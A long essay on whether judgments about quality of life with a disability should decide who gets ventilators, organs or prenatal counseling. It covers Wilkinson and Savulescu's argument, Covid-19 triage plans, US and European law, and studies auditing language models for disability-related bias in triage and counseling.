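Wilkinson and Savulescu compare two conditions that can require a ventilator for years. Children with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome (CCHS) need one during sleep but can run, talk and go to school during the day. Children with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy may eventually be able to move only their eyes. If the costs and chances of survival were similar, Wilkinson and Savulescu would give the ventilator to the child with CCHS.

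They accept that outsiders are often too negative about disability, and they cite research in which people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralyzed, generally report being happy. But they think their argument still holds, because Betty's doctor should choose the operation that leaves her without impairment even if life with cerebral palsy is better than most people expect. They also deny that their view ranks people's worth, because the worse operation would be less valuable for Betty without making her life less valuable.

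They reply that Harris's view leads to implausible conclusions. If only the wish to live matters, a patient with less than a 1% chance of survival should have the same chance of treatment as one who is certain to survive. Newborns have no preferences about treatment, so equal preferences cannot explain why newborns have equal claims to it.

The step from one infant to two is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody loses when Betty's doctor chooses the better operation, but when a doctor chooses between two infants, one dies so that the other can have what the doctor expects to be a better life. A critic can also accept choosing patients by their chance of survival and still reject choosing them by quality of life. As Wilkinson and Savulescu point out, treating ten patients with a 90% chance of survival saves about nine lives, while treating ten with a 9% chance saves about one. Someone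 who values every life equally has good reason to save nine people instead of one, but choosing patients by quality of life doesn't save more people.

Length of benefit is a harder question for this critic. Few people would toss a coin between an infant who would live for one day and an infant who would live to old age, although either choice saves one life. Anyone who counts length but not quality needs a reason for treating the two differently. One possible reason is that researchers can check predictions of survival against what happens to patients, while someone else must always judge the quality of life of a person who cannot communicate.

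Wilkinson and Savulescu recommend a more cautious policy than maximizing QALYs. They would ignore small differences in prognosis and give an equal chance of treatment to everyone whose quality of life would be above a decent minimum. They suggest that deaf and blind patients could be above it. They also think a society may choose to ignore disability altogether, to counter the devaluation of disabled lives, as long as it accepts that other patients may die as a result.

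A threshold protects most disabled people from small errors in judgment, but it makes errors about people near the threshold matter more. Many of these people, such as infants with severe SMA, cannot report on their own lives. Wilkinson and a colleague had earlier estimated that long-term ventilation for these infants costs about $900,000 per QALY. Their estimate assumes a cost of $100,000 a year and a quality-of-life weight of 0.11, which is from the lower end of caregivers' ratings for a broader group of muscle diseases. At the caregivers' average rating of 0.36, the cost would be about $280,000 per QALY.

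Even with a quality-of-life weight of 1, the treatment would cost $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, well above NICE's threshold. A biased weight can make a treatment look much less cost-effective than it is, but the price alone may be enough to rule it out.

### What the Covid-19 plans did

The pandemic forced governments to decide which of these grounds to use if ventilators ran out. Most American plans relied mainly on chance of survival, often estimated with a score of how well a patient's organs were working. Few openly ranked patients by quality of life, but several put disabled people at a disadvantage in other ways.

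Alabama's 2010 plan listed severe intellectual disability among the conditions that could make someone a poor candidate for a ventilator. The state withdrew it in April 2020 after disability groups complained to the federal government. The plan relied on diagnosis rather than individual prognosis, but an intellectual disability does not by itself show that ventilation will fail.

The scores could also mislead. The widely used SOFA score includes a test of consciousness that depends partly on speech, so a patient who never speaks can appear sicker than they are. In England, NICE recommended a frailty scale in March 2020 to help decide who should get intensive care. The scale measures how much help people need with daily life, which is a poor guide to the survival chances of a healthy young person with cerebral palsy. Within days, NICE said doctors should not use it for people with stable long-term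 disabilities.

Under New York's 2015 guidelines, hospitals would have ranked people who arrived with their own ventilators along with everyone else, and could have given those ventilators to other patients. If the man from the diving accident had gone to the hospital with pneumonia, he could have lost the ventilator that kept him alive.

These plans are good evidence of what officials were prepared to do, but few states formally put them into effect, so they are weak evidence of how many disabled people lost treatment. Decisions like the one about Hickson could happen without one.

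### What the law allows

#### The United States

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its rule under this law, which is in Title 45 of the federal regulations. The rule bars these hospitals from denying treatment because of a belief that a disabled person's life has less value or "is not worth living".

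The ban also applies when hospitals adopt special standards for emergencies, according to an HHS fact sheet. A physician who refuses a ventilator to a patient with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia, simply because the patient's quality of life will be poor after recovery, "likely violates Section 504". But hospitals may refuse treatment that would not work. In the Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), HHS adds that doctors may be able to consider a patient's prognosis when it affects whether treatment is likely to work.

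In the same document, HHS describes a case that shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Doctors referred an unresponsive 25-year-old woman with a developmental disability to a hospice. A second opinion led to surgery on the shunt in her brain, and she lived for many more years. The doctors' group that reported the case suspected that a mistaken assumption about her usual quality of life had influenced the referral.

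Another section of the rule restricts QALYs. It bars hospitals and other recipients of HHS money from denying or limiting care with "any measure, assessment, or tool that discounts the value of life extension" because of disability. This includes tools they license from others, so it would presumably cover a commercial AI system. HHS says the rule doesn't ban any particular method of assessing value, only its discriminatory use. The section mentions only life extension, so it doesn't address the reverse effect, in which giving life with a disability a higher weight makes a cure look less valuable.

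Both sections remain in force, although other parts of the rule have changed. On September 23, 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down provisions that required services in the most integrated setting appropriate to a disabled person's needs. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the main provisions affected, which do not include the sections on treatment and value assessment. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule intact. In October, HHS also excluded gender dysphoria that does not result from a physical impairment, a change that DREDF (2026) condemned.

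More changes may follow, because HHS announced in May that it would consider reopening the substance of the 2024 rule (Disability Scoop, *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare*, 2026).

A second rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI. Health providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty is fairly clear for a risk score with a "disability" box, but less clear for a language model that reads a whole medical record in which a disability is one detail among thousands. A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against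 Gender Identity Discrimination*, those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination.

#### Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks to health and fundamental rights, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify which of the four grounds a triage system may use. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

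In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care ran short. The court found that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect them. It accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a ground for deciding who gets intensive care, but cited experts who warned that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives and might wrongly treat a disability as a sign of a poor prognosis.

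Parliament responded in 2022 with a law requiring doctors to allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' current, short-term chance of survival. It also barred them from withdrawing treatment from one patient to save another with a better chance. Doctors challenged the law, and in September 2025 the court struck it down because it restricted their professional freedom and the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The decision removed the national law that had excluded quality of life from these choices, but the court did not approve the use of quality of life or reject short-term survival as a criterion.

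## Experiments on AI systems that rank patients

Researchers have begun to test whether details that should not matter, such as a patient's race or insurance, change how language models rank patients. They have found that some details do. Almost none of the experiments included disability, so they provide only indirect evidence about quality-of-life bias in triage.

### How a triage audit works

The usual method is a counterfactual audit. If the man from the diving accident came to an emergency department with pneumonia, a researcher could give a model two versions of his record, identical except that only one mentions his tetraplegia, and see whether his rank changes. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) uses this method in a simulated disaster, with pairs of invented patients who have the same severity and story but differ in one demographic attribute.

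An audit needs a standard for the right answer, because a changed answer doesn't show which of the two was better. Pneumonia is more dangerous for someone with his injury, so a model that ignored the tetraplegia would be making a mistake. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used the judgment of clinicians, who consulted published guidelines and assigned each case one of four urgency levels. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but clinicians who underestimate life with a disability could build the same bias into it.

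Patients' actual outcomes are a more independent standard. In a hypothetical audit, a researcher has 1,000 pairs of patients who looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair got worse. A model prioritizes the patient who got worse in 700 pairs. The researcher then adds a detail to that patient's record in every pair, and the model switches away from that patient in 80 pairs and toward them in 20. Counting only changed answers would give a total of 100. Comparing those changes with the outcomes shows that 80 were harmful and 20 were helpful, so the model is now right in 640 pairs.

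Patient outcomes are harder to use when testing for disability bias. If a researcher adds "tetraplegia" to the record of a man who can walk, his recovery does not show how a man with tetraplegia would have done. A better test would start with the records of patients who have the disability and remove the mention of it. Outcomes also depend on how staff treated the patient. Suppose an audit counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If doctors kept a disabled patient out of intensive care because they expected a poor quality of life, the audit would wrongly count that patient as having done well.

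### Stigma in emergency records

Philip Jarrett and colleagues ran the strongest triage experiment so far, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts to pair emergency patients with similar severity on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and which should get priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three models identified the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

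The researchers then added details of 18 kinds to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons, Alexander reports. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it made a model stop choosing the patient who later deteriorated. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

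Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the wordings in the published examples differ in facts as well as tone, so some of the difference may not come from stigma. One example compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical situations. Another compares an established patient with several chronic conditions to one with 17 visits in a year.

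The results matter for some disabled people, because a psychiatric history can go with a psychosocial disability and people with chronic conditions may visit emergency departments often. But neither account lists a physical, sensory or intellectual disability among the added details. The results don't show that the models rated anyone's quality of life. A simpler explanation is that they gave less weight to these patients' symptoms, as staff sometimes do with patients they call "frequent flyers".

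The models compared pairs of patients from old records, so the answers didn't affect anyone's care. The effects also varied widely in size between models. Jarrett recommends that hospitals test each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

### Details that stand in for a disability

A model can treat disabled patients differently even if their records never name a disability, because other details can indicate it indirectly. Such details are called proxy variables. An address, for example, can be a proxy for income. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients, even though race was not an input.

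In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 possible proxies on 220 emergency records. GPT-4o mini scored each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Zhang compared each record's original score with its scores after adding a favorable or an unfavorable description. For about three-quarters of the proxies, the two descriptions led to significantly different scores.

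Two of the proxies are relevant to disability. One described the patient unfavorably as someone who "lives alone in an assisted facility" and has limited daily interaction, or favorably as someone who lives with family in a stable home. The other described the patient unfavorably as often discharged to a nursing facility or rehabilitation center, or favorably as typically returning home.

A model that treated such details as signs of low urgency could delay care for many disabled people, but one that treated them as signs of high urgency might be sensibly allowing for frailty. The first description also combines living alone, living in a facility and seeing few people, so a changed score would not show which of these mattered. Neither description indicates how satisfied the patient is with life, and many residents of such facilities are there because of old age or a short recovery.

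Proxies can also move disabled people up the queue. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. Zhang points out that this could favor White patients, who were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with similar acuity. It could also favor the man from the diving accident, who may need an ambulance for any trip to the hospital because he depends on a ventilator.

This small study tested one model that is now old, and it mainly reported changes in scores rather than errors measured against patients' outcomes. It is useful as a list of details to test, but it is weak evidence about how current models treat people who live in care facilities.

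### Stigmatizing language in medical notes

Newer models have a similar problem with the tone of doctors' notes. For *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues wrote invented cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They then replaced neutral phrases with stigmatizing ones of three kinds:

- **Doubt** questions what the patient reports, as when a note says a man "is insisting" that his pain is a 10 out of 10.
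- **Blame** treats a problem as the patient's own failing.
- **Maligning** uses insulting or stereotyped descriptions, such as "narcotic dependent".

In one example of blame, the neutral note says that a man could not take his medicine consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The stigmatizing note calls him "noncompliant" and puts his "trouble" getting there in quotation marks. Wording like this could make a wheelchair user's lack of transport look like a character flaw.

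The researchers prepared 15 texts of each case, one neutral and 14 with different kinds and amounts of stigmatizing language. They combined each text with 128 sets of patient characteristics, such as name, age and gender, which gave 1,920 versions of each case. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans for each version. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans 50 and the most comprehensive plan 100. All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language, and one such sentence was enough to change their decisions significantly. Demographic characteristics had much smaller effects.

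The models' decisions changed most for fibromyalgia, where the choices included completing forms for workplace accommodations. A patient whose note expressed doubt could therefore lose help with a disability as well as medication. Doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or maligning did. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia was especially affected because no objective test can confirm what the patient reports.

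The models also filled in a questionnaire about attitudes toward the patient, such as respect and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate discomfort. The answers became more negative for all nine models in all four conditions, even where treatment decisions changed little. None of the questions was about the patient's quality of life. A model that rates a patient as likely to exaggerate her pain may neglect her even if it would predict that she has a good quality of life.

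More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

A higher treatment score does not always mean better care, since the top score for sickle cell disease went to the strongest dose of an opioid. Some of the paired phrases also differ in content, as "frequently overuses oxycodone" describes a more serious problem than "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". But these differences cannot explain all of the effect, because other changes, such as writing "insisting" about the same pain score, add no medical information.

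### Choosing who gets a kidney

Organ transplants involve a more direct choice between patients because there are fewer organs than people who need them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. Each question described two patients and one kidney. The first set varied the patients' age, drinking and number of dependents. The second replaced dependents with general health, which was either skin cancer in remission or no other major problems. Other questions included obesity, serious crimes, waiting time, expected years of life gained from the transplant and hours of work after it.

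Disability was not one of the attributes, but two of them could put disabled patients at a disadvantage. In the controversial cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years gained and to work hours after the transplant. A woman who can work only ten hours a week because of a disability could lose the kidney to someone who can work forty, even if the model doesn't estimate how satisfied she is with her life. If her disability shortens her life expectancy, the smaller number of years gained would also count against her. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current.

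In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three models rank 15 candidates for each of 20 kidneys, using US transplant records. They gave the first candidate 14 points, the second 13 and so on down to 0, then compared the average points of different groups. They compared groups only by gender and ethnicity. If the same scoring were applied to disability, an average of 5 points would place disabled candidates two places below the overall average of 7.

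The database includes quality-of-life indicators, but the closest feature the experiment used was whether the candidate worked for income. Even a difference between working and non-working candidates would be hard to interpret, because kidney failure can make it hard to work. Comparing disabled and non-disabled candidates with similar medical prospects would be more informative, if the records identified such candidates.

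Models don't always rank one patient above another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which one patient's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to kidney failure. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient who had not engaged in the harmful behavior. Models did so 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most chose at random instead, and they rated deciding based on the behavior as more unfair than people did.

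The study varied patients' behavior and their knowledge of its risks, not disability, so its results may be less reassuring for disabled patients than they seem. The results also differ from those of the earlier kidney experiment, in which models rarely used the option to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their scenarios, where the two patients were otherwise identical and the behavior did not affect their medical prospects.

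An audit for disability bias could run into the same problem. If the only difference between two patients is that one is blind, a model may choose at random because the test makes the fairness issue obvious. The same model might still rank the blind patient second when the two also differ in age, work and waiting time. This has not been shown, but the possibility is a good reason to test both kinds of case.

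### Which audits include disability

The largest audits of bias in medical decisions mostly examine characteristics other than disability. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes an audit by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions with the same clinical information. The summary reports effects of race, housing, income, sexual orientation and gender identity, but does not mention disability.

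Its results also show that bias doesn't always mean less care. The models sent patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care more often, and recommended more invasive procedures and mental health assessments for them. A model could similarly give disabled patients too high a priority or order unnecessary procedures for them, and an audit that checked only for neglect would miss these errors.

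Smaller audits have similar gaps:

| Audit | Characteristics it covers |
|---|---|
| *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) | Race, language, insurance, housing, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care |
| Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* | Sex and race |
| *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* | Sex, ethnicity, education, income, insurance |
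| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | Race, sex, barriers to access |

In an earlier experiment, *Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues had GPT-4 play doctors who could save only one patient. The simulated doctors tended to favor patients who resembled them. The reported biases concerned race, gender, age, politics and sexual orientation, so we can't tell whether a simulated doctor without a disability would also favor patients without one.

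Some of this research covers disability. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies published by January 2025 and cited one on disability status. Race, ethnicity and gender were the most common subjects. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, gives race, age, gender, socioeconomic status and location as examples in its instructions for creating resource-allocation questions. Someone who followed these examples would leave out disability, though the instructions don't exclude it.

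*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examined how language models decide whether people with neurodevelopmental disorders qualify for support. The models tended to define disability by limits on physical activity. Only two models' definitions included the psychological, communicative and social needs that psychologists emphasized. The models' decisions also didn't always fit their own assessments of how well a person functioned.

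This could deny help to an autistic man who walks easily but struggles to communicate. The model would underestimate how much support he needs, which is almost the reverse of assuming his life is worse than it is. The error would also affect his eligibility for help, not his rank among patients. No published experiment appears to have changed a stated disability in a patient's record, measured the effect on the patient's rank and shown that a judgment about quality of life caused the change.

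### What a lower rank would show

Even if a model ranked a patient lower after learning of a disability, quality-of-life bias would be only one possible cause.

The disability may be clinically relevant, for instance because it lowers the patient's chance of survival. A model may also apply a fact about a group too readily to one person. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models gave transgender candidates more appointments for HIV and mental health, and cisgender candidates more for gynecology. The study suggests that models may treat a need as urgent for an individual because it is common in the group. A model might likewise rank a man with tetraplegia lower because such patients survive less often on average, even when his own prospects are good.

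Another possibility is that the model gives less weight to what the patient reports, which fits the large effect of doubt in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. This could be a particular problem for people whose disability affects speech, memory or mental health, because staff may already have described them as unreliable in the medical notes.

Sensitivity to wording could also explain a change. Zhang found that for some proxies, the favorable and unfavorable descriptions moved the urgency score in the same direction. If both "has no history of mental illness" and a history of depression raised the score, for instance, the model would seem to be reacting to the mention of mental illness rather than to whether the patient had a history of it. *Same Facts, Different Updates* examines another way the form of a request can matter, by comparing answers given in a single step with answers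 given after a model has already made a recommendation.

A good experiment would start with real patients who have a disability and whose outcomes are known. It would pair each with a similarly ill patient, including some pairs in which the disabled patient deteriorated and some in which the other patient did. It would then compare the model's choices when the record mentions the disability and when it doesn't. If mentioning the disability made the choices worse, the researchers could change other parts of the record one at a time.

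| Possible cause | Change to the record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance | Add an accurate individual prognosis | The effect shrinks |
| Distrust of the patient's report | Add test results that confirm the symptoms | The effect shrinks |
| Sensitivity to wording | State the same disability in several neutral ways | The effect varies with the phrase |
| Quality-of-life bias | Add the patient's own high rating of life satisfaction | The effect shrinks |

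Test results can also change the prognosis, so the researchers would need to vary the two separately where possible. For example, one version of a case could include a scan that confirms the patient's pain without changing the expected outcome, and another could give a prognosis but leave the cause of the pain uncertain. They would also need a control sentence of similar length, since any added text might change the AI's answer.

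The life-satisfaction rating also needs to be tested on non-disabled patients. Suppose that, among pairs in which the disabled patient deteriorated, a model gives that patient priority in 60% of cases when the disability isn't mentioned and 50% when it is. Adding that the patient is very satisfied with life raises the 50% to 58%. If the same sentence raises the 60% only to 61%, it has reduced the gap from 10 percentage points to 3, which would be good evidence that an assumption about quality of life contributed to the lower rank.

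This result would not be conclusive, because a satisfied patient may also seem less depressed or more likely to recover. The researchers could state the patient's level of depression and chance of recovery separately, then check whether the satisfaction rating still affects the ranking. They could also use the direct test described earlier to have the model estimate life satisfaction with each disability, and check whether the disabilities for which it underestimates satisfaction most also lower a patient's rank most.

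Finally, researchers could change the task. If a model ranks a disabled patient normally for urgent care but much lower for the last ventilator, even when chance and length of survival are equal, distrust of symptoms is a less likely explanation. The ventilator question asks the model to choose whose life to save, so an opinion about each patient's quality of life has more opportunity to affect the answer.

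## What AI systems tell patients and parents about life with a disability

A biased judgment in triage can make a patient lose a place in a queue, while bias in counseling harms patients or parents through what they hear, what is left out and which information comes first. They may then make a choice they can't reverse, such as ending a pregnancy or refusing a ventilator.

Harm from omission is hard to detect. A reviewer can mark a sentence as wrong if it tells a blind cook to touch a hot pan, but an answer that leaves out everything about adult life with a disability may contain no false sentences.

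Prenatal diagnosis is the clearest example, because many parents know little about the condition when they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. *Down Syndrome in British Maternity Care* (Rutter, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87.3% of pregnancies in England with a confirmed prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome ended in termination in 2021. This doesn't show that anyone misled the parents, many of whom might have made the same choice with better information.

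### What parents hear from medical staff

Researchers know much more about what medical staff tell parents after a prenatal diagnosis than about what chatbots tell them. Meredith's *Non-Directive Prenatal Counseling* describes a survey of 242 US parents of children with Down syndrome, all diagnosed prenatally between 2016 and 2021. Sixty-one percent reported that their obstetrician said sorry or acted as if the diagnosis was bad news. One parent recalled a clinician's question from 2019 that presented a prediction about the child's life as fact: "How do you feel about your child not having good quality of life?"

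Meredith's team treated an apology or a "bad news" manner from the obstetrician as a sign of implicit bias. Only 17% of parents whose obstetricians showed this sign said they received accurate, up-to-date and balanced information that they could understand, compared with 51% of the other parents. This is a rough measure, since a doctor may apologize out of sympathy for a frightened parent. Parents who left the appointment upset may also have rated both the doctor's manner and the information poorly. Still, about half of the other parents didn't report receiving such information either.

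In Britain, Rutter and colleagues surveyed 280 mothers of children with Down syndrome born between 2019 and 2022. Most (58%) felt that staff had presented the news neutrally, and 34% felt that they had presented it as negative. The American figure is higher partly because it counted any apology, while Rutter and colleagues asked how staff had mainly presented the news.

The British mothers also said whether they had received the right amount of information about five topics. These are the results for prenatal and postnatal diagnoses combined:

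| Topic | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Support available to families | 70% | 1% |
| Everyday family life | 66% | 5% |
| Abilities of people with Down syndrome | 58% | 7% |
| Medical aspects | 42% | 11% |
| Other difficulties | 38% | 21% |

Mothers who wanted more medical information outnumbered those who wanted less, so cutting the list of complications would not have solved the problem. The largest gaps were in information about support and ordinary life. One mother asked staff to put her in touch with other families, but they couldn't.

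Of 52 mothers who answered a question about pressure after a prenatal diagnosis, ten had felt pressured to end the pregnancy and none to continue it. Of 45 who had told staff they were continuing, 22 said someone mentioned termination again. One mother said she was offered a termination 15 times, the last 20 minutes before the birth.

Both surveys covered only parents who had the child, and the British one recruited through charities. Parents who ended a pregnancy might have found the same conversations fair, or might have wanted different information. Parents see their child's life up close, but they are still outsiders in the sense used here. The surveys therefore show what information these parents lacked, not how people with Down syndrome rate their own lives.

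### What tests of counseling chatbots score

Few genetic counselors seem to use specialized chatbots so far. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, 18 of 204 surveyed counselors and students (8.8%) used them or recommended them to patients. But parents can ask a general chatbot without a counselor, and several studies have tested the quality of these chatbots' answers.

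One of the most thorough tests concerns thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder whose severe forms require lifelong transfusions. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) first had four models answer 1,080 textbook questions five times each. All four, including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash, got more than 90% of the single-choice and true-or-false questions right. They scored between 72% and 87% on harder questions with several correct options.

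The models then used the records of 150 real couples to interpret each test report, estimate the genetic risk, predict the child's symptoms and recommend what to do. Six senior counselors scored every task for accuracy and completeness. All four models did worse than human experts on every task except interpreting the report, where only Gemini was significantly worse. The counselors found 145 severe errors, meaning errors that could mislead a clinical decision or do worse, and 76 of these were in predicting symptoms.

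Such errors matter for quality of life, since a couple told that a mild form will be severe will also expect a worse life for their child. But none of the eight scores specifically measured how well an answer described daily life. The scorers gave top marks to answers that fully matched clinical guidelines and medical facts, so a recommendation could get them without mentioning school, work or how adults with thalassemia feel about their lives.

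The standard may not be neutral either. Zhong and colleagues write that the cornerstone of prevention is reducing the birth rate of severely affected children through screening and informed decisions. A counselor with that goal might not notice if a model's recommendation leaned toward termination.

Other tests have similar gaps. *An Underexplored Frontier* covers 12 studies of language models that inform patients with rare diseases. Eight measured accuracy, but few looked at qualities such as empathy. *Addressing Patient Questions on Spinal Muscular Atrophy* used 15 common questions from Google about definition, screening, diagnosis and treatment, with no category for life with the condition. *Evaluating the use of generative artificial intelligence* used 102 questions on four rare diseases, including questions about prognosis and counseling, but it aimed to check whether the answers were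 accurate and harmless. No published test appears to have scored whether a chatbot accurately tells parents how people with a condition rate their own lives.

A chatbot could also pass on judgments that someone else has built into its sources. Ghasemnejad and colleagues suggest that their AI system's quality-of-life profiles may help counselors answer parents' questions. But a fixed rule rated every intellectual disability trait, as well as impaired mobility, as harming quality of life, regardless of what was in the published abstracts the system retrieved. Parents who heard the intellectual disability rating from a counselor might reasonably assume that it came from research on how people with intellectual disabilities live.

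Parents may also rank conditions differently from the health professionals whose views shaped the system's severity tiers. Ghasemnejad and colleagues cite a study in which 320 expectant women and their partners gave a shortened life more weight than an intellectual disability, although the professionals' framework puts both in the top tier. Ghasemnejad's team suggests that a screening program could use the parents' ranking instead. That would fit families' priorities better, but most expectant parents also lack experience of living with the conditions they are ranking.

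### Two accurate answers to the same question

Suppose a prenatal test finds a made-up genetic condition, and the parents ask a chatbot what their child's life would be like. One possible answer is:

> About 40% of children with this condition need heart surgery in their first year. Nearly all have a learning disability, and most start to talk late. Thyroid disease and hearing loss are more common than in other children.

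Another answer gives the same facts and then continues:

> About half of adults with the condition have a job, and most live with family or in their own home with some help. Your area has an early-intervention program and a parents' group. In a survey, adults with the condition rated their lives 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 for other adults. The survey left out the one in five adults with the condition who could not answer the questions.

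Both answers are accurate, and both score 5 out of 5 on a test that gives one point for each of the five medical facts. If the test also gives one point each for work, housing, local support and quality-of-life ratings from people with the disability, the first answer scores 5 out of 9 and the second scores 9.

Researchers could also compare the two answers using the direct test described earlier, in which volunteers read a model's text. Suppose volunteers who read the first answer predict that an adult with the condition would rate life at 4.5, and those who read the second predict 6.9. The first group's prediction would be 2.9 points too low, and the second group's only 0.5. The first answer leaves readers to rely on whatever they already believed about life with the condition, even though it doesn't describe that life as bad. A chatbot can therefore leave quality-of-life bias in place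 even if it would have given an accurate estimate when asked.

Researchers can also measure how much of an answer is about risk. *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes* (2026) used a language model to sort passages from 2,024 doctors' notes by how they presented the options. All the patients had previously had a cesarean and could reasonably have chosen either another one or a vaginal birth. Language about risk took up a much larger share of the counseling passages in the notes for repeat cesareans. The doctors may have steered patients toward surgery, or they may have written more about risk because the patients had already chosen surgery. Researchers could use the same method on chatbots' answers about disability. They could also change the order of the facts in those answers and see whether readers' predictions change.

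### How trials of prenatal chatbots define success

Women and Infants Hospital of Rhode Island plans to randomly assign 1,470 pregnant women to either an in-person session with a genetic counselor or at least 30 minutes with Prenatal GENEie, a chatbot in English and Spanish, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prenatal Genetics Chatbot Trial*. In an earlier trial of 258 people, users of a previous version scored 66% on a knowledge test, compared with 55% for patients who received the usual information from their provider.

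The trial was due to start around the beginning of 2026 and finish in March 2029. Its registry record, *Prenatal Genetics Chatbot Trial*, still listed it as "not yet recruiting" on May 9, 2026, but the hospital had last updated the record in July 2025, so recruitment may have started since then.

Syfrah, another site that copies registry records, lists two main outcomes for the trial. One is the change in a woman's score on 30 true-or-false questions about prenatal genetics. The other is the share of women who have a screening test of fetal DNA in the mother's blood. The researchers will also record whether women have any prenatal test, how conflicted they feel about their decision and how satisfied they are with the information.

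None of these outcomes directly measures what parents expect life with a disability to be like. The trial also excludes women whose doctors have already noticed a fetal anomaly or who had an earlier pregnancy involving a chromosomal condition. These exclusions make sense for a trial about deciding whether to have a test, but they leave out many of the women most likely to ask about life with a disability.

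The number of people who take a test is a questionable measure of counseling, because well-informed people may decline it. SWHR's *Maternal Health Network Meeting Addresses Novel Approaches for Education* describes short videos that used neutral words, such as "chance" instead of "risk". People who watched one knew more about their options and felt less conflicted than people who did not, and fewer of them took the test.

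The Rhode Island researchers recognize that no option is right for everyone. They also hope the chatbot will increase testing, because they think lower rates among minority patients probably reflect a lack of informed choice. They may be right, but a higher rate alone wouldn't show that more women had made an informed choice.

Another trial, at the Cleveland Clinic, was recruiting as of February 2026, with a target of 600 pregnant patients. Its chatbot, OPUS, is meant to help them make informed decisions about testing, but the only main outcome Syfrah lists is the time a patient spends in the chatbot. Patients might spend a long time there because the answers are useful or because they are confusing. The comparison group doesn't use the chatbot, so this outcome cannot show which group was better informed.

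### Whether a fuller answer steers parents

Genetic counselors have traditionally tried to inform parents without steering them, an ideal called non-directiveness. In *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, Houtz and Mueller (2025) trace this ideal to the profession's efforts to distance itself from eugenics, the movement that tried to prevent the birth of people it considered inferior. They add that critics have increasingly challenged the ideal and that counselors now focus more on the psychological and social side of their work.

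By this standard, the longer answer about the made-up condition may seem suspect, because the facts it adds make continuing the pregnancy more attractive. The bioethicist Art Caplan raised a similar objection to American laws on information about Down syndrome, arguing that they require a positive spin and overturn the norm of neutrality.

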